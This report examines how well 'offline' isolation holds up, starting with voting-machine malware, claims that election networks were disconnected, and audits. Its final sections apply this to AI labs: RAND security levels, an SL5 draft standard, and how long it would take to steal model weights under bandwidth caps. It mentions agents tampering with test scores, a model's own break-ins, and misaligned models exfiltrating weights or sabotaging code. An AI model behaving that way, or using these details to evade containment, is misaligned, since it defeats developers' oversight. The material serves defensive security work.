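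Georgia planned to distribute 31,826 voting machines among its 159 counties, an average of about 200 each. Suppose malicious code infects the central computer in a county with 200 machines and alters the election definition. Staff copy the definition onto ten USB sticks and use each stick on 20 machines. If the machines have a flaw that lets an altered definition run code, all 200 will be infected by the time staff finish, even though none is connected to a network. Staff can't skip a machine, because it has no ballot to show without the definition. OpenAI's sandboxes similarly needed files from the company's package server to do their work.

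A card from one infected machine may also infect the central computer if that computer's software has a flaw in how it reads results. At the next election, the central computer can infect the rest of the county's machines.

### The Princeton study of a Diebold machine

In 2006, Princeton researchers Feldman, Halderman and Felten examined an AccuVote-TS for their paper *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*. The AccuVote-TS was a Diebold touchscreen machine that recorded votes electronically and kept no paper ballots. In that November's election, 385 American counties used this model or a newer version of it. The researchers got their machine from a private party. Its software dated from 2002, and Diebold had since released newer versions.

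The machine ran code from a memory card without checking where the code came from, and the researchers wrote a demonstration virus that exploited this. An infected machine infected any card inserted into it, and an infected card infected any machine that started up with it inserted. The virus then installed a program that moved votes from one candidate to another and changed the machine's records to match.

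The virus could spread through ordinary election work even if the central computer was clean. Diebold described a process in which staff used a few voting machines to load data onto stacks of cards, which then went into thousands of other machines. Poll workers could also combine results by inserting the cards from several machines into one. Technicians installed software updates from cards too, and an infected machine could appear to install the update while copying the virus onto the card, which would infect the next machine the technician updated. The researchers concluded that the only sure way to clean a machine was to open it and install a special chip.

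Election workers test machines before an election. O'Brien's *Inside Georgia's effort to secure voting machines as experts raise concerns* shows this testing in one Georgia county. These tests can find a faulty screen or a missing candidate, but the Princeton program stayed inactive during testing and changed votes only when the machine was in election mode.

The researchers ran the virus only in their laboratory, so they did not measure how fast it would spread in a real county. Careful handling of the memory cards could slow it down, but Feldman and colleagues cite a study of the May 2006 primary in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where more than 15 per cent of polling places reported at least one problem with the security seals. The county also had no established way to track who held the cards on their way back to the election office.

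### California's review of three manufacturers

The Princeton team had one old machine from one manufacturer. In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. In *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner, who led the source-code and document reviews, describes separate "red teams" assigned to attack the systems. The reviewers had two months to study the hardware, software, documentation and source code, according to Government Technology.

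According to the report on Diebold's source code, quoted by Scoop, one skilled person with temporary access to a single voting machine could plausibly spread malicious code to every machine in a county's polling places and to its election servers. This added a return route to the Princeton findings, from the polling place to the central computer. In *California source code study results*, Rubin (2007) quotes the Hart report's summary, according to which many of the possible attacks would be extremely hard to detect and correct.

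All three manufacturers had sold certified systems. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), whose team took part in the California review, explain that certification companies had mostly tested whether a system worked and whether people could use it, and had done no substantial security testing.

The reviewers did not check whether anyone had used these flaws. The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems* records that Bowen hadn't asked them to search past elections for malicious code, because there was no time. They also tested the systems as certified, without any extra precautions counties might have adopted, so some counties may have been better protected than the findings suggest.

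Schneier writes in *More on the California Voting Machine Review* that Bowen withdrew approval from the Diebold and Sequoia systems and one Hart system, then reapproved them with conditions. Halderman says Georgia used the same Diebold models until the end of 2019 without patching the flaws.

### Dominion's ImageCast X

Georgia replaced its Diebold machines with the ImageCast X, made by Dominion Voting Systems. It is an ordinary Android tablet connected to a laser printer. The voter makes choices on the screen and gets a paper ballot that lists them as text and encodes them in a QR code. A separate scanner counts the votes from the QR code, which voters can't read.

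In September 2020 a federal court let experts for a group of voters and campaigners test the equipment as part of a lawsuit against the state. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University received an ImageCast X and a scanner, both set up as they would be for a Georgia election, along with the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. They spent about 12 person-weeks on the work. The court kept their July 2021 report sealed until June 2023, when it released a version with some technical details removed.

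The most serious finding was a flaw in how the ImageCast X loads election definitions, which lets a suitably altered definition run any code with full control of the device. Somebody who controls a county's central computer could therefore infect all the county's voting machines without touching them. The equipment Halderman lists does not include a central computer. The demonstration covered the step from an altered file to an infected machine and assumed the break-in at the county office.

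CISA separately examined and confirmed the findings. Its *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) lists nine flaws, including the one in how the machine loads election definitions and another that could let malicious code spread between devices on removable media. To exploit any of them, an attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the election management system, or the ability to change files before staff load them.

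One of the nine weaknesses was that the ImageCast X didn't properly check that its applications came from the manufacturer. It resembles the weakness that the Princeton team had found 16 years earlier in the Diebold machine, which didn't check who had written the code it ran. Checking digital signatures would help with applications because the manufacturer can sign them in advance. It would help less with election definitions because the county office produces those itself, and an infected central computer could sign a malicious one.

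CISA also recommends using read-only media to install files on the machines. This would prevent an infected machine from copying malicious code onto a USB stick that staff then use on another machine. But an infected central computer could still put a malicious file on the media when creating it. Read-only media also can't carry results back, because the scanners have to write to their cards.

EAC (2022), the federal commission that certifies voting systems, warned that products from manufacturers other than Dominion might have similar undiscovered flaws. It also said its newer guidelines would require testers to try to break into a system before certification. Halderman reports that, according to EAC, none of the flaws in the ImageCast X broke the rules under which it had been certified.

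### MITRE's reply for Dominion

Dominion hired MITRE in March 2022 to assess Halderman and Springall's report. MITRE had no access to Georgia's equipment, so it assumed that the attacks worked as described and asked whether anyone could use them to change an election result under Georgia's normal procedures. It considered six attacks and judged all of them "operationally infeasible".

MITRE's argument is partly about scale, because five of the six attacks affect only one machine or polling place at a time. In a statewide race with 5 million votes, a half-point margin is 25,000 votes, so an attacker would have to switch 12,500 votes. MITRE assumes about 225 ballots per machine, so the attacker would have to switch every ballot on 56 machines, or one ballot in 20 on about 1,100 machines. Somebody would have to tamper with each of those machines without being noticed, and MITRE is probably right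 that this is impractical.

The sixth attack goes through the central computer, and MITRE accepts that it could affect a whole county. But an average county's 200 machines would produce only 45,000 ballots. To overturn that statewide race, the attacker would have to switch more than a quarter of the county's votes, which would look very strange. Overturning a close local race would take far fewer switched votes. For a statewide race, the attacker would probably have to infect several central computers or tamper with the files before they reach the counties. MITRE mentions a Dominion facility as one place where somebody might do this.

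MITRE considered the attack through the central computer infeasible mainly because of the access it requires. The attacker would need a copy of Georgia's voting software, equipment for testing, and a way to change the election definition before staff distribute it. In a footnote, MITRE says its assessment "assumes strict and effective controlled access to Dominion election hardware and software".

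In early 2021, election insiders in Coffee County, Georgia, repeatedly gave outsiders access to the election management system and voting equipment over several weeks. The outsiders copied the software and distributed it widely. Skoglund (2022), who analysed the evidence for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit, found that the copies included software from almost every component of Georgia's election system. He concluded that nobody could regain control of the software, so the risk had increased for every county in the state.

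For four of the six attacks, MITRE lists the difficulty of getting Georgia's software without "the help of an insider or intruder" as one of the main obstacles. In Coffee County, outsiders copied the software with insiders' help more than a year before MITRE's analysis, although Skoglund's declaration came five months after MITRE's report. Halderman wants MITRE to withdraw the report, and more than 25 security experts signed a letter asking for the same.

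The Coffee County breach seriously weakens MITRE's conclusion about access, but it does not weaken the argument about scale. Someone with the stolen software could develop and test an attack at leisure, but would still have to get into other counties' central computers at the right time. Audits of the printed text might also expose an attack that changed only the QR codes. MITRE says it lacks the information to judge an attack that changed the text too.

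Georgia's officials drew a broader conclusion than MITRE did. In *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger says that MITRE's report shows "voting machines do not flip votes". But MITRE had assumed that an attacker with enough access could make them flip votes, and it concluded that the security of the ImageCast X software depends on people following procedures.

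The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported another reply, that Halderman found the flaws only because he had unique access to the system. He did have generous access, but he answers that testers routinely receive passwords and that an attacker could get around them in several ways. The reply is also less convincing after Coffee County, where unauthorised people had access to the equipment for weeks.

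Generous access is reasonable in a test of whether an attack is possible. Halderman and Springall proved that an altered definition can take control of the machine, and this is true however they got the machine. They could not show that anyone had used the flaw, or how likely that was. CISA says it has no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaws in any election. MITRE knows of no attempt to do so, and Halderman knows of no evidence that anyone has used them to change votes.

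That agreement is some evidence, but the machines' own records can't be conclusive. CISA warns that malicious software could disguise itself on the device, and Halderman found that anyone with access to a machine could edit its logs. Estimating the likelihood of an attack would require knowing how often unauthorised people gain access to central computers and how many of them have the skill and desire to change votes. Such access did occur in Coffee County, but that is not evidence that anybody changed a vote.

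### Computers reserved for election work

A common precaution is to reserve the central computer for election work and keep email, web browsers and office programs off it. It should also have no outside network connection, which CISA recommends and MITRE assumes is the case in Georgia.

Removing general-purpose programs closes the email and web routes that most untargeted malware uses to reach an office computer. Removing them also helps on an offline computer, because files still reach it. Suppose a clerk receives a list of candidates by email as a spreadsheet and carries it to the central computer on a USB stick. If the spreadsheet contains a malicious macro, the macro may run if that computer has a spreadsheet program. Without one, the clerk has to convert the list to plain text first, which removes the macro.

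The rule also means nobody needs the computer to print a letter or look at photographs, so people bring fewer USB sticks to it. An allowlist of programs is practical here, as it is on industrial machines.

A voting machine with no browser still has Windows and the software Windows needs to handle files, USB drives and printers. Some of this software, such as the drivers that let Windows communicate with a device, runs as soon as somebody plugs in a drive. Stuxnet used flaws in Windows itself, so removing the browser would not have kept it out.

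The manufacturer's own programs also remain, and they exist partly to read files from elsewhere. The Dominion manuals that MITRE reviewed include guides to an "Election Data Translator", an "Audio Studio" and the program that tallies the results. A flaw in any program that accepts outside files could let malicious code in.

The voting machines need the same treatment as the central computer. Georgia's version of the ImageCast X came with a text editor and a terminal emulator, a program for typing commands directly to the operating system, although voting requires neither. Halderman and Springall found that anyone with access to a machine could use these programs to change its logs and take control of it. The machine's version of Android had received no updates, even for security, since 2015.

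Updates are harder to manage than unnecessary programs because the office needs them. Voting software also has to pass certification again after a change. Dominion's corrected software entered federal testing in October 2022, and the EAC certified it in March 2023, 20 months after Halderman and Springall submitted their report. Georgia then announced that it would not install the new version until after the November 2024 presidential election, more than three years after the state's lawyers received the report.

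Election officials have reasons to update voting machines slowly. A faulty update just before an election could disable thousands of them, and Georgia would have had to update more than 30,000. But because of the delay, the state planned to hold a presidential election on machines with flaws that CISA had said officials should address "as soon as possible". Halderman adds that by announcing the delay, Georgia told attackers which software version to prepare for.

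An update can also make a machine less secure. Georgia installed one on its Dominion ImageCast X machines in October 2020, and Halderman and Springall found that it let anyone with brief physical access install software on them. CISA confirmed that the update could have this effect even when staff followed Dominion's instructions.

Offices therefore need to check the machines after each update, usually by comparing a checksum of the installed software with the one for the certified version. But the ImageCast X uses its own software to calculate the checksum it displays, so malicious code could make it show the expected value. CISA advises officials to use a supplementary method that Dominion recommends. Georgia said in 2023 that it would check the software's checksums in every county, but Halderman argues that malware could hide from the kind of check the state performs. In Georgia, even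 a reliable check would only confirm that the machines were running the certified version, which had the known flaws.

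## Whether election systems described as offline were offline

MITRE assumed that Georgia's central election computers had no outside connection, and election officials across the United States had long said the same about their own. Kevin Skoglund, the security consultant who later analysed the Coffee County evidence, doubted this. In July 2018, he and nine other specialists began searching the internet for election systems that were supposed to be offline.

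### The 2019 scan

Vice's technology site, Motherboard, published the researchers' findings in August 2019. The researchers believed they had found 35 election systems over the previous year, nearly all in 10 American states. All 35 appeared to use equipment from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the country's largest voting-machine company.

The systems were online because some counties want fast results on election night. Voting machines send their totals by modem to a server behind a firewall at the county office. The server and firewall are supposed to be online only for a couple of minutes before the election, to test the link, and then for long enough to receive the results.

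The search started from one internet address that a member of the group came across in a public document about Rhode Island. Other documents showed that ES&S combined a certain series of firewall with specific file-transfer and remote-access programs. The researchers looked for that combination in Censys, a search engine that scans the internet every week and records which devices respond. They repeated the search periodically to see which systems stayed online.

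Some systems were online all year. Others came online only around elections but stayed online for about a month. At least 19 were still online in the week of publication, including one in Miami-Dade County. In a later NBC report, quoted by Election Law Blog, Skoglund said the group had found more than 35 systems and was still finding others. NBC counted systems in 11 states and the District of Columbia.

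ES&S replied that the firewall protected everything important. Gary Weber, a vice president, told Motherboard that nothing connected to the firewall "is exposed to the internet" and that nobody could address the election management system from outside. The company also argued that the modems carry only unofficial results. Poblete, writing for WisPolitics, quotes it as saying these are sent "over secure communication channels". Official totals come from the memory cards that poll workers deliver.

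ES&S had long called its election management systems air-gapped, but it confirmed that in counties that transmit results, these systems connect to the same firewall as the receiving server. That makes the network segmented rather than air-gapped. With correct rules and current software, the firewall might well have kept intruders out. But Wisconsin's firewalls had gone six months without a critical patch in 2018, and seven of the servers ran a file-transfer program that its maker had stopped supporting in January 2017.

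The argument about unofficial results is true but covers only part of the risk. A computer behind the firewall also added up the official votes, and in some counties the election management system there also programmed the voting machines. An intruder who got past the firewall might have been able to alter more than the early totals shown on television. ES&S had also been wrong about its equipment before. Engadget's *Key U.S. election systems could have been exposed online* (2019) reports that, after repeated denials, the company admitted in 2018 that some of its election management systems had contained remote-access tools.

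The researchers could see only the firewalls and could not tell how well they were configured, because federal law forbade further probing. They confirmed that some of the systems in Wisconsin, Florida and Rhode Island belonged to election offices but could not confirm the rest. A few were probably demonstration systems. Two outside specialists checked the search method and found it sound. Nobody claimed that an intruder had used any of the connections.

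Some officials evidently didn't know their systems were online. In August 2018 the researchers reported their findings to a national centre that passes security warnings to election offices. Two Florida systems went offline within about two weeks, but two in Michigan were still online a year later. Wisconsin's election security lead had advised counties to disconnect, and was surprised to learn from Motherboard that some systems were still connected. Milwaukee County's election director said hers was online for a special election the following week, but Skoglund told her it had been online since September 2018. She said she had learned only the week before that it should be offline between elections.

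### Maricopa County's counting centre

Maricopa County, Arizona, said its vote-counting equipment had been offline during the 2020 election. KJZZ's *Fann hopes a new report restores confidence in elections* (2022) reports that contractors hired by the state Senate to review the election claimed they couldn't verify this without the county's network equipment, which officials refused to hand over.

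The two sides settled by appointing a special master, former congressman John Shadegg, to examine the equipment and answer the Senate's questions. Three computer experts helped him. Each side nominated one, and those two chose the third. The county paid for the work.

*Answers to Senate Questions Regarding Maricopa County Election Network* (Shadegg, 2022) describes two separate networks. The county's technology office keeps voter registration records on a network with internet access. Staff count ballots at another site, in a locked and continuously filmed centre. The team found no wired or wireless connection between that centre and anything outside it, and no evidence that the counting equipment had ever connected to the internet.

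The inspection is good evidence about the centre when the team visited, but weaker evidence about November 2020. The state's attorney general had asked for the 2020 machines to be locked away, so the team inspected their replacements and relied on the county's assurance that the old ones had been equally isolated. The team also had no network logs to check. Shadegg writes that the switches connecting the machines were simple models that keep no logs, although elsewhere he says the centre had no switches. He also found no evidence that anyone had deleted data, but this finding is weak because the network kept no logs.

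Maricopa County had better evidence about the original machines. After the election, it hired two federally accredited laboratories to test them, and neither found any sign of internet connectivity, according to the county's *Correcting the Record* (2022). The tests were not fully independent, because the county chose the laboratories, but together with Shadegg's inspection they make a hidden connection unlikely.

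Staff copied the totals onto a newly opened USB drive, took it out of the centre to a separate computer that distributed the results, and later returned it to the centre for storage. The malware that ESET studied crossed air gaps on drives that made such round trips. The procedure is safe if nobody plugs a returned drive into a counting machine, and Shadegg doesn't say whether anything prevents that.

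### Seven hours in Coffee County

Network isolation was irrelevant to the breach in Coffee County, Georgia. On 7 January 2021 four employees of a data company, SullivanStrickler, went to the county's election office and spent about seven hours copying data from much of its equipment. They left with the software on a hard drive. Skoglund found evidence of at least two more breaches that month, on 18–19 and 25–29 January.

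Two months earlier the state had warned counties not to give out copies of election software, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *He boasted about breaching election computers, forever linking Fulton and Coffee County*. The warning did not stop insiders from letting the visitors in. The breach came to light because a participant boasted about it in a recorded phone call. A state official was still denying it in April 2022, according to The Current's *Sleepy Coffee County wakes to national spotlight* (2022), until video from the county office showed the visitors arriving. Apparently nobody outside the office had been checking the footage.

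State investigators then interviewed only about 15 people in 13 months. According to Lawfare, they relied mostly on documents and testimony, the vast majority from the voters' lawsuit over Georgia's machines. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Georgia decided to replace the county's equipment. Replacing it removed the risk that the visitors had left something behind, but did not affect the copies already in circulation.

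### How to check a claim of isolation

Skoglund's scan could find only devices that answered incoming traffic, so it missed any set to ignore scanners. The group also looked for Dominion and Hart systems, but these had less distinctive setups, and the search returned thousands of unrelated devices. A county's election systems could therefore have been online even if the scan found none of them.

A scan from outside can also miss a machine that only makes outgoing connections. Finding such a machine requires a test from inside. The same kind of test would have exposed the internet access in Irregular's environments.

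A simple test from inside can still miss an indirect path, such as the one through OpenAI's package server, so the tester has to list every service the isolated machine is allowed to contact and try to get out through each one. The tester should also look around the room for modems, because one that staff plug in for ten minutes on election night won't appear in a test the week before.

One test isn't enough, since connections change. Rhode Island's system went online and offline during the year, and a single scan while it was offline would have missed it. Continuous logs of network traffic would record connections made between tests, and in Maricopa they might have let the Senate answer its question directly. The logs need to be stored where an intruder in the isolated network can't edit them.

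Whoever checks that a system is offline should not be the one who installed it. ES&S installed and configured the firewalls for most of its customers, and Skoglund believes that some officials told the public their systems were offline because they didn't know otherwise. AI developers relied on Irregular in much the same way.

### The federal guidelines on wireless parts

The EAC certifies voting equipment against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), and it adopted version 2.0 of them on 10 February 2021. Under version 2.0, a certified system must not be able to connect wirelessly or to an outside network, so an office that wants to transmit its results must first move them to separate equipment.

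These rules exclude the arrangement that Skoglund's group found, in which central computers and the receiving server shared an internet-facing firewall. But they apply only to the certified system, and ES&S's transmission setup was never part of its federally certified configuration. Counties used it anyway, with their states' permission. A state that wants its election offices to follow the new rules will still have to check what equipment those offices have connected.

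The main objection in 2021 concerned wireless hardware. Shortly before the vote, the EAC's leaders dropped wording that many people had read as a ban on wireless chips. The final version lets a chip stay in the machine if the manufacturer disables it. Security experts warned that a mistake or malicious software could switch the chip back on. The EAC replied that the guidelines were still a major improvement. The experts had the better technical argument, because it is easier for an inspector to confirm that a chip is absent than that it will stay off. But many ordinary computer parts come with wireless built in, so a ban would have narrowed manufacturers' choice of components.

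Compliance with the guidelines is voluntary unless state law requires it, according to EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). It took more than four years for the first system, Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, to be certified to version 2.0, in July 2025. In early 2026, EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) listed 88 systems, only two of which met version 2.0. By October 2026 the EAC had certified four: two versions of Verity Vanguard, one system from Smartmatic and one from VotingWorks (2026), a non-profit whose software is open source. EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) lists seven more.

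Few voters use the new systems yet. Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* lists six Virginia jurisdictions that planned to start using Vanguard in November 2026. ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the company's systems in use are certified only to version 1.0, which dates from 2005.

There is some evidence that the new standard improves security. In CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026), a Princeton researcher who examined Vanguard for Texas in 2025 reports that he found a few flaws but judged it much better designed than older systems. He had previously doubted that a standard could make manufacturers build secure machines. This is one expert's view of one product, and he warns that a test laboratory without enough expertise could still pass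 a system that does not meet the standard.

### Federal examinations in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, confirmed that it had tested voting machines from Puerto Rico. It claimed that the voting system there made extensive use of cellular modems that connected to networks outside the United States. ODNI gave no detailed evidence for this, according to Lyngaas (2026), *Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard’s office obtained and tested voting machines*.

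Skoglund, whose scan had embarrassed the industry, was unimpressed. He told Lyngaas that offices sometimes use modems to send encrypted totals, which isn't alarming in itself, and that any modems in Puerto Rico were probably external ones that staff plug in for a few minutes. He hadn't examined the machines either. Records of when the modems were connected and what was attached to them could settle the question. ODNI hasn't published that kind of detail, though the 2019 researchers did.

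The Telegraph India's *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near* says an ODNI report on voting machines nationally also lists outdated software and the ability to connect to the internet among their weaknesses. The ability to connect doesn't establish that any machine was connected. The article's sources knew of no evidence that anyone had manipulated votes.

In July the White House released a set of previously classified assessments. According to one of them, quoted in the White House's *Vulnerabilities in Electronic Voting and Ballot-Counting Systems* (2026), registration databases, electronic pollbooks and official election websites are the most vulnerable. This fits the 2020 incident in Maricopa, where an outsider used a script to collect voter records from the internet-connected registration system.

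Mojave Research, a federal contractor, also found vulnerabilities in election systems but no evidence of altered votes. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Voting machine researchers say federal work abruptly ended*, the company's executives said in August that the government then ended their work abruptly, and they linked a Trump adviser to pressure on the company. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires voting systems to undergo penetration testing, as EAC (2026) mentions in a presentation to state officials. This requirement may be more useful in the long run.

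### Paper ballots and risk-limiting audits

Paper ballots let officials correct a wrong count without first finding out whether the computers were offline. People can read the ballots themselves, so software that altered the electronic totals can't also alter the evidence. VVSG 2.0 requires that no software fault can change a result without being detected.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported outcome. If the sample doesn't support that outcome strongly enough, they draw more, and if necessary they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that a wrong winner will pass the audit.

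Suppose a county's computers count 100,000 ballots and report that Adams beat Baker by 55 per cent to 45 per cent. The county sets a risk limit of 5 per cent. In one standard method, officials start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each Adams ballot they draw, because 55 per cent is 1.1 times an even share, and by 0.9 for each Baker ballot. They accept the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. After 600 ballots, 330 for Adams and 270 for Baker, the score is about 20.2 and the audit can stop.

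Now suppose malicious code had changed the totals and the race was really a tie. Adams and Baker ballots would turn up equally often, and the average of 1.1 and 0.9 is 1, so the score would have no tendency to rise. The chance that it would ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, and it would be smaller if Baker had really won. So officials would go on to a full hand count and find the true result at least 95 times in 100.

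Officials would need to examine many more ballots in a close race, about 15,000 on average for a reported result of 51 to 49 per cent.

The method depends on people reading the ballots. After the 2016 presidential election, some Wisconsin counties recounted ballots by running them through the scanners again, so any fault in the scanners' software would have produced the same wrong total. Officials also have to keep the ballots secure, and the paper has to show what voters chose. If an infected ImageCast X printed the wrong name and the voter didn't notice, an audit would confirm the error.

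American practice varies by state. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said it would require random audits of paper ballots, according to Just the News' *Homeland Security warns of Chinese parts in election machines* (2026). The department may have trouble enforcing the requirement because the Constitution gives states authority over how they run elections.

### Why AI developers can't rely on audits

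An audit can protect an election's integrity because the ballots still exist after the computers have failed. AI developers can protect some things in a similar way. If an agent may have tampered with its test scores, testers can rerun the tasks on clean machines, provided they kept the tasks and the scoring program out of the agent's reach. If a developer suspects that someone has altered its model weights, it can compare them with a protected copy.

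Theft is different because it leaves the original weights intact. A developer can check them and find every number correct while a thief runs a copy elsewhere. Investigators may learn how the thief got in, and the developer can close that route, but neither step retrieves the copy.

Harm to outsiders is also hard to reverse. OpenAI could rerun ExploitGym after July 2026 and get valid scores. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it couldn't make the contents of four private code repositories secret again. Developers can therefore tolerate some doubt about a test's isolation if only its score is at stake, but they need to verify the isolation beforehand if a failure could release the weights or let an agent attack somebody else's systems.

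## Designs for keeping model weights on a separate network

A developer can't recall a stolen copy of a model, so it has to prevent the theft. The most detailed designs come from a 2024 RAND study, which proposed five security levels, and a March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which turns the highest level into requirements for networks, buildings and chips. Both designs use the large size of the weights to make them very slow to copy out.

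### Five levels of security

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers, behind access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | On servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few central places, on dedicated machines, behind interfaces that make copying hard |
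| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | On physically separate equipment, with a hardware limit on everything it sends out |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | On a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-proof devices |

The researchers asked experts to score 38 routes of attack from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success against an ordinary technology company with basic security, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. An attack counts as a success even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs but 4 for criminal syndicates. Placing a spy among a company's job applicants scores 1 for criminals, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions.

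At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. RAND suggests letting them use a narrow interface that the security team has checked, or run any code on a machine that limits its total output, for example to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. They could also work freely in a sealed room with no network connection, provided that no storage device enters or leaves. About 50 people would have access to such a room, and only 20 could make full copies of the weights.

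At SL4, the output limit covers every connection, and hardware such as a low-capacity cable enforces it. The suggested yearly limit is 5 per cent of the size of the weights. Requests to the model pass through simple purpose-built chips that can't run arbitrary code. The developer also installs test software alongside the weights. This software constantly tries to copy itself to the internet, so that staff find out if it ever succeeds.

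At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means, and several people must approve each transfer. Staff may not plug in an outside device, even to repair a system that has stopped working.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It said that with off-the-shelf products and standard practices, it was "not currently feasible to defend an internet-connected system" against a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for a company whose customers reach its models over the internet. The proposed solution is a device like the tamper-resistant modules that hold the most valuable cryptographic keys. It would store the weights and answer requests, but would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND's researchers knew of no such device.

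The interviewed experts disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The contributors they credit include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI and the technology chief of Irregular, whose test environments later turned out to be open to the internet. A credit doesn't imply endorsement, and the draft isn't binding. It is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding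 to.

The design is meant to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything public. It has six main parts.

The developer trains, studies and uses its most valuable models on an **air-gapped network**, which has no connection to outside networks. Every machine on the network, and every place where staff can use it, is in a "Red Zone", a room built largely to the American rules for handling secret intelligence. These rooms have radio shielding, no wireless devices and normally no windows. The network may cover several sites, including offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

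**Weight enclaves** are smaller networks inside the SL5 network. They hold the machines that need the weights, for example to train a model, run it or examine its internal workings. These machines have only the software they need, and every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. Researchers can't try out new code there. They and AI models that conduct research run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 network. For example, a model in an enclave might write the code for an experiment and send it out as text, and a machine outside the enclave would run the code and return the results.

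**One facility per enclave.** An enclave can't extend across two buildings in different cities, and no network cable may connect two enclaves directly.

One design uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave an enclave. Software can't raise the limit, so the cap still works if an intruder takes over every computer inside and nobody notices. The draft gives no figure because the right one depends on the size of the model. Inbound traffic isn't capped, so code and training data can enter faster.

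**Encrypted media for larger transfers.** Staff use encrypted disks to move anything too big for the cap. For example, to copy a finished model to a second enclave, they would have to carry it there on a disk.

**Screening of incoming data.** All outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors search it for content designed to sabotage or mislead a model, and people review some or all of what the detectors flag. Staff record which version of the detector checked each file, so they can recheck the file when detection improves. Rechecking will probably be necessary, given the draft's strong doubts about today's detectors.

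The enclaves exchange code and requests with the rest of the SL5 network through controlled connections, so they are segmented, although Thiergart and colleagues call them air-gapped. The SL5 network itself is no longer strictly air-gapped if a cable carries its traffic to another city. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure such long-distance links against a state.

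They also postpone measures specifically against misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Some existing measures would help anyway. The cap slows a model that tries to send out its own weights as much as it slows a thief, and the draft justifies shielded equipment racks partly on the grounds that a model could signal through radio emissions. But a cap doesn't stop a model from sabotaging research with a small change to code, and the model reviewing that code might also be misaligned.

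### What the cap does to a theft

An intruder could copy out 1 terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed inside a data centre. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 93 days.

A model that serves the public needs a much higher limit. If it produces a million tokens a second and each token takes 4 bytes, its answers need 32 megabits a second. An intruder who replaced the answers with pieces of the weights could extract all the weights in about three days.

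Dividing the service among 100 enclaves would not help against an intruder who controlled them all, because each could send a different hundredth of the weights. Encoding tokens more compactly would help a little. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 fits into 17 bits, which would lower the necessary bandwidth limit to 17 megabits a second and lengthen the theft to between five and six days.

However, a thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, so if the developer stores 16, the thief needs only a quarter of the data. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and a few of those parts might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. The table shows how this assumption changes the times.

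| Outbound limit | All 1,000 GB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | A tenth, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 32 megabits a second | 2.9 days | 17 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| 50 GB a year (the SL4 example) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

These times are proportional to the model's size, so a cap protects a 10-terabyte model ten times as long as a 1-terabyte model. Both RAND and Thiergart et al. acknowledge that the method will stop working if developers fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models.

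A delay of 93 days is useful only if someone discovers the theft within that time. Anthropic took more than six months to find one of the break-ins by its own model, even though it had the records. The cap should therefore be low enough that the weights would be out of date before a thief had all of them. Of the limits in the table, only 50 gigabytes a year comes close.

Insiders can also divide the work of removing the weights. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher at SL3 a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or five months for a 4-bit copy. Together, the quotas allow 600 gigabytes a year, which exceeds the 1 per cent limit suggested for the same arrangement unless the model is at least 60 terabytes in size. A developer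 therefore has to cap the total across all accounts as well as each person's share.

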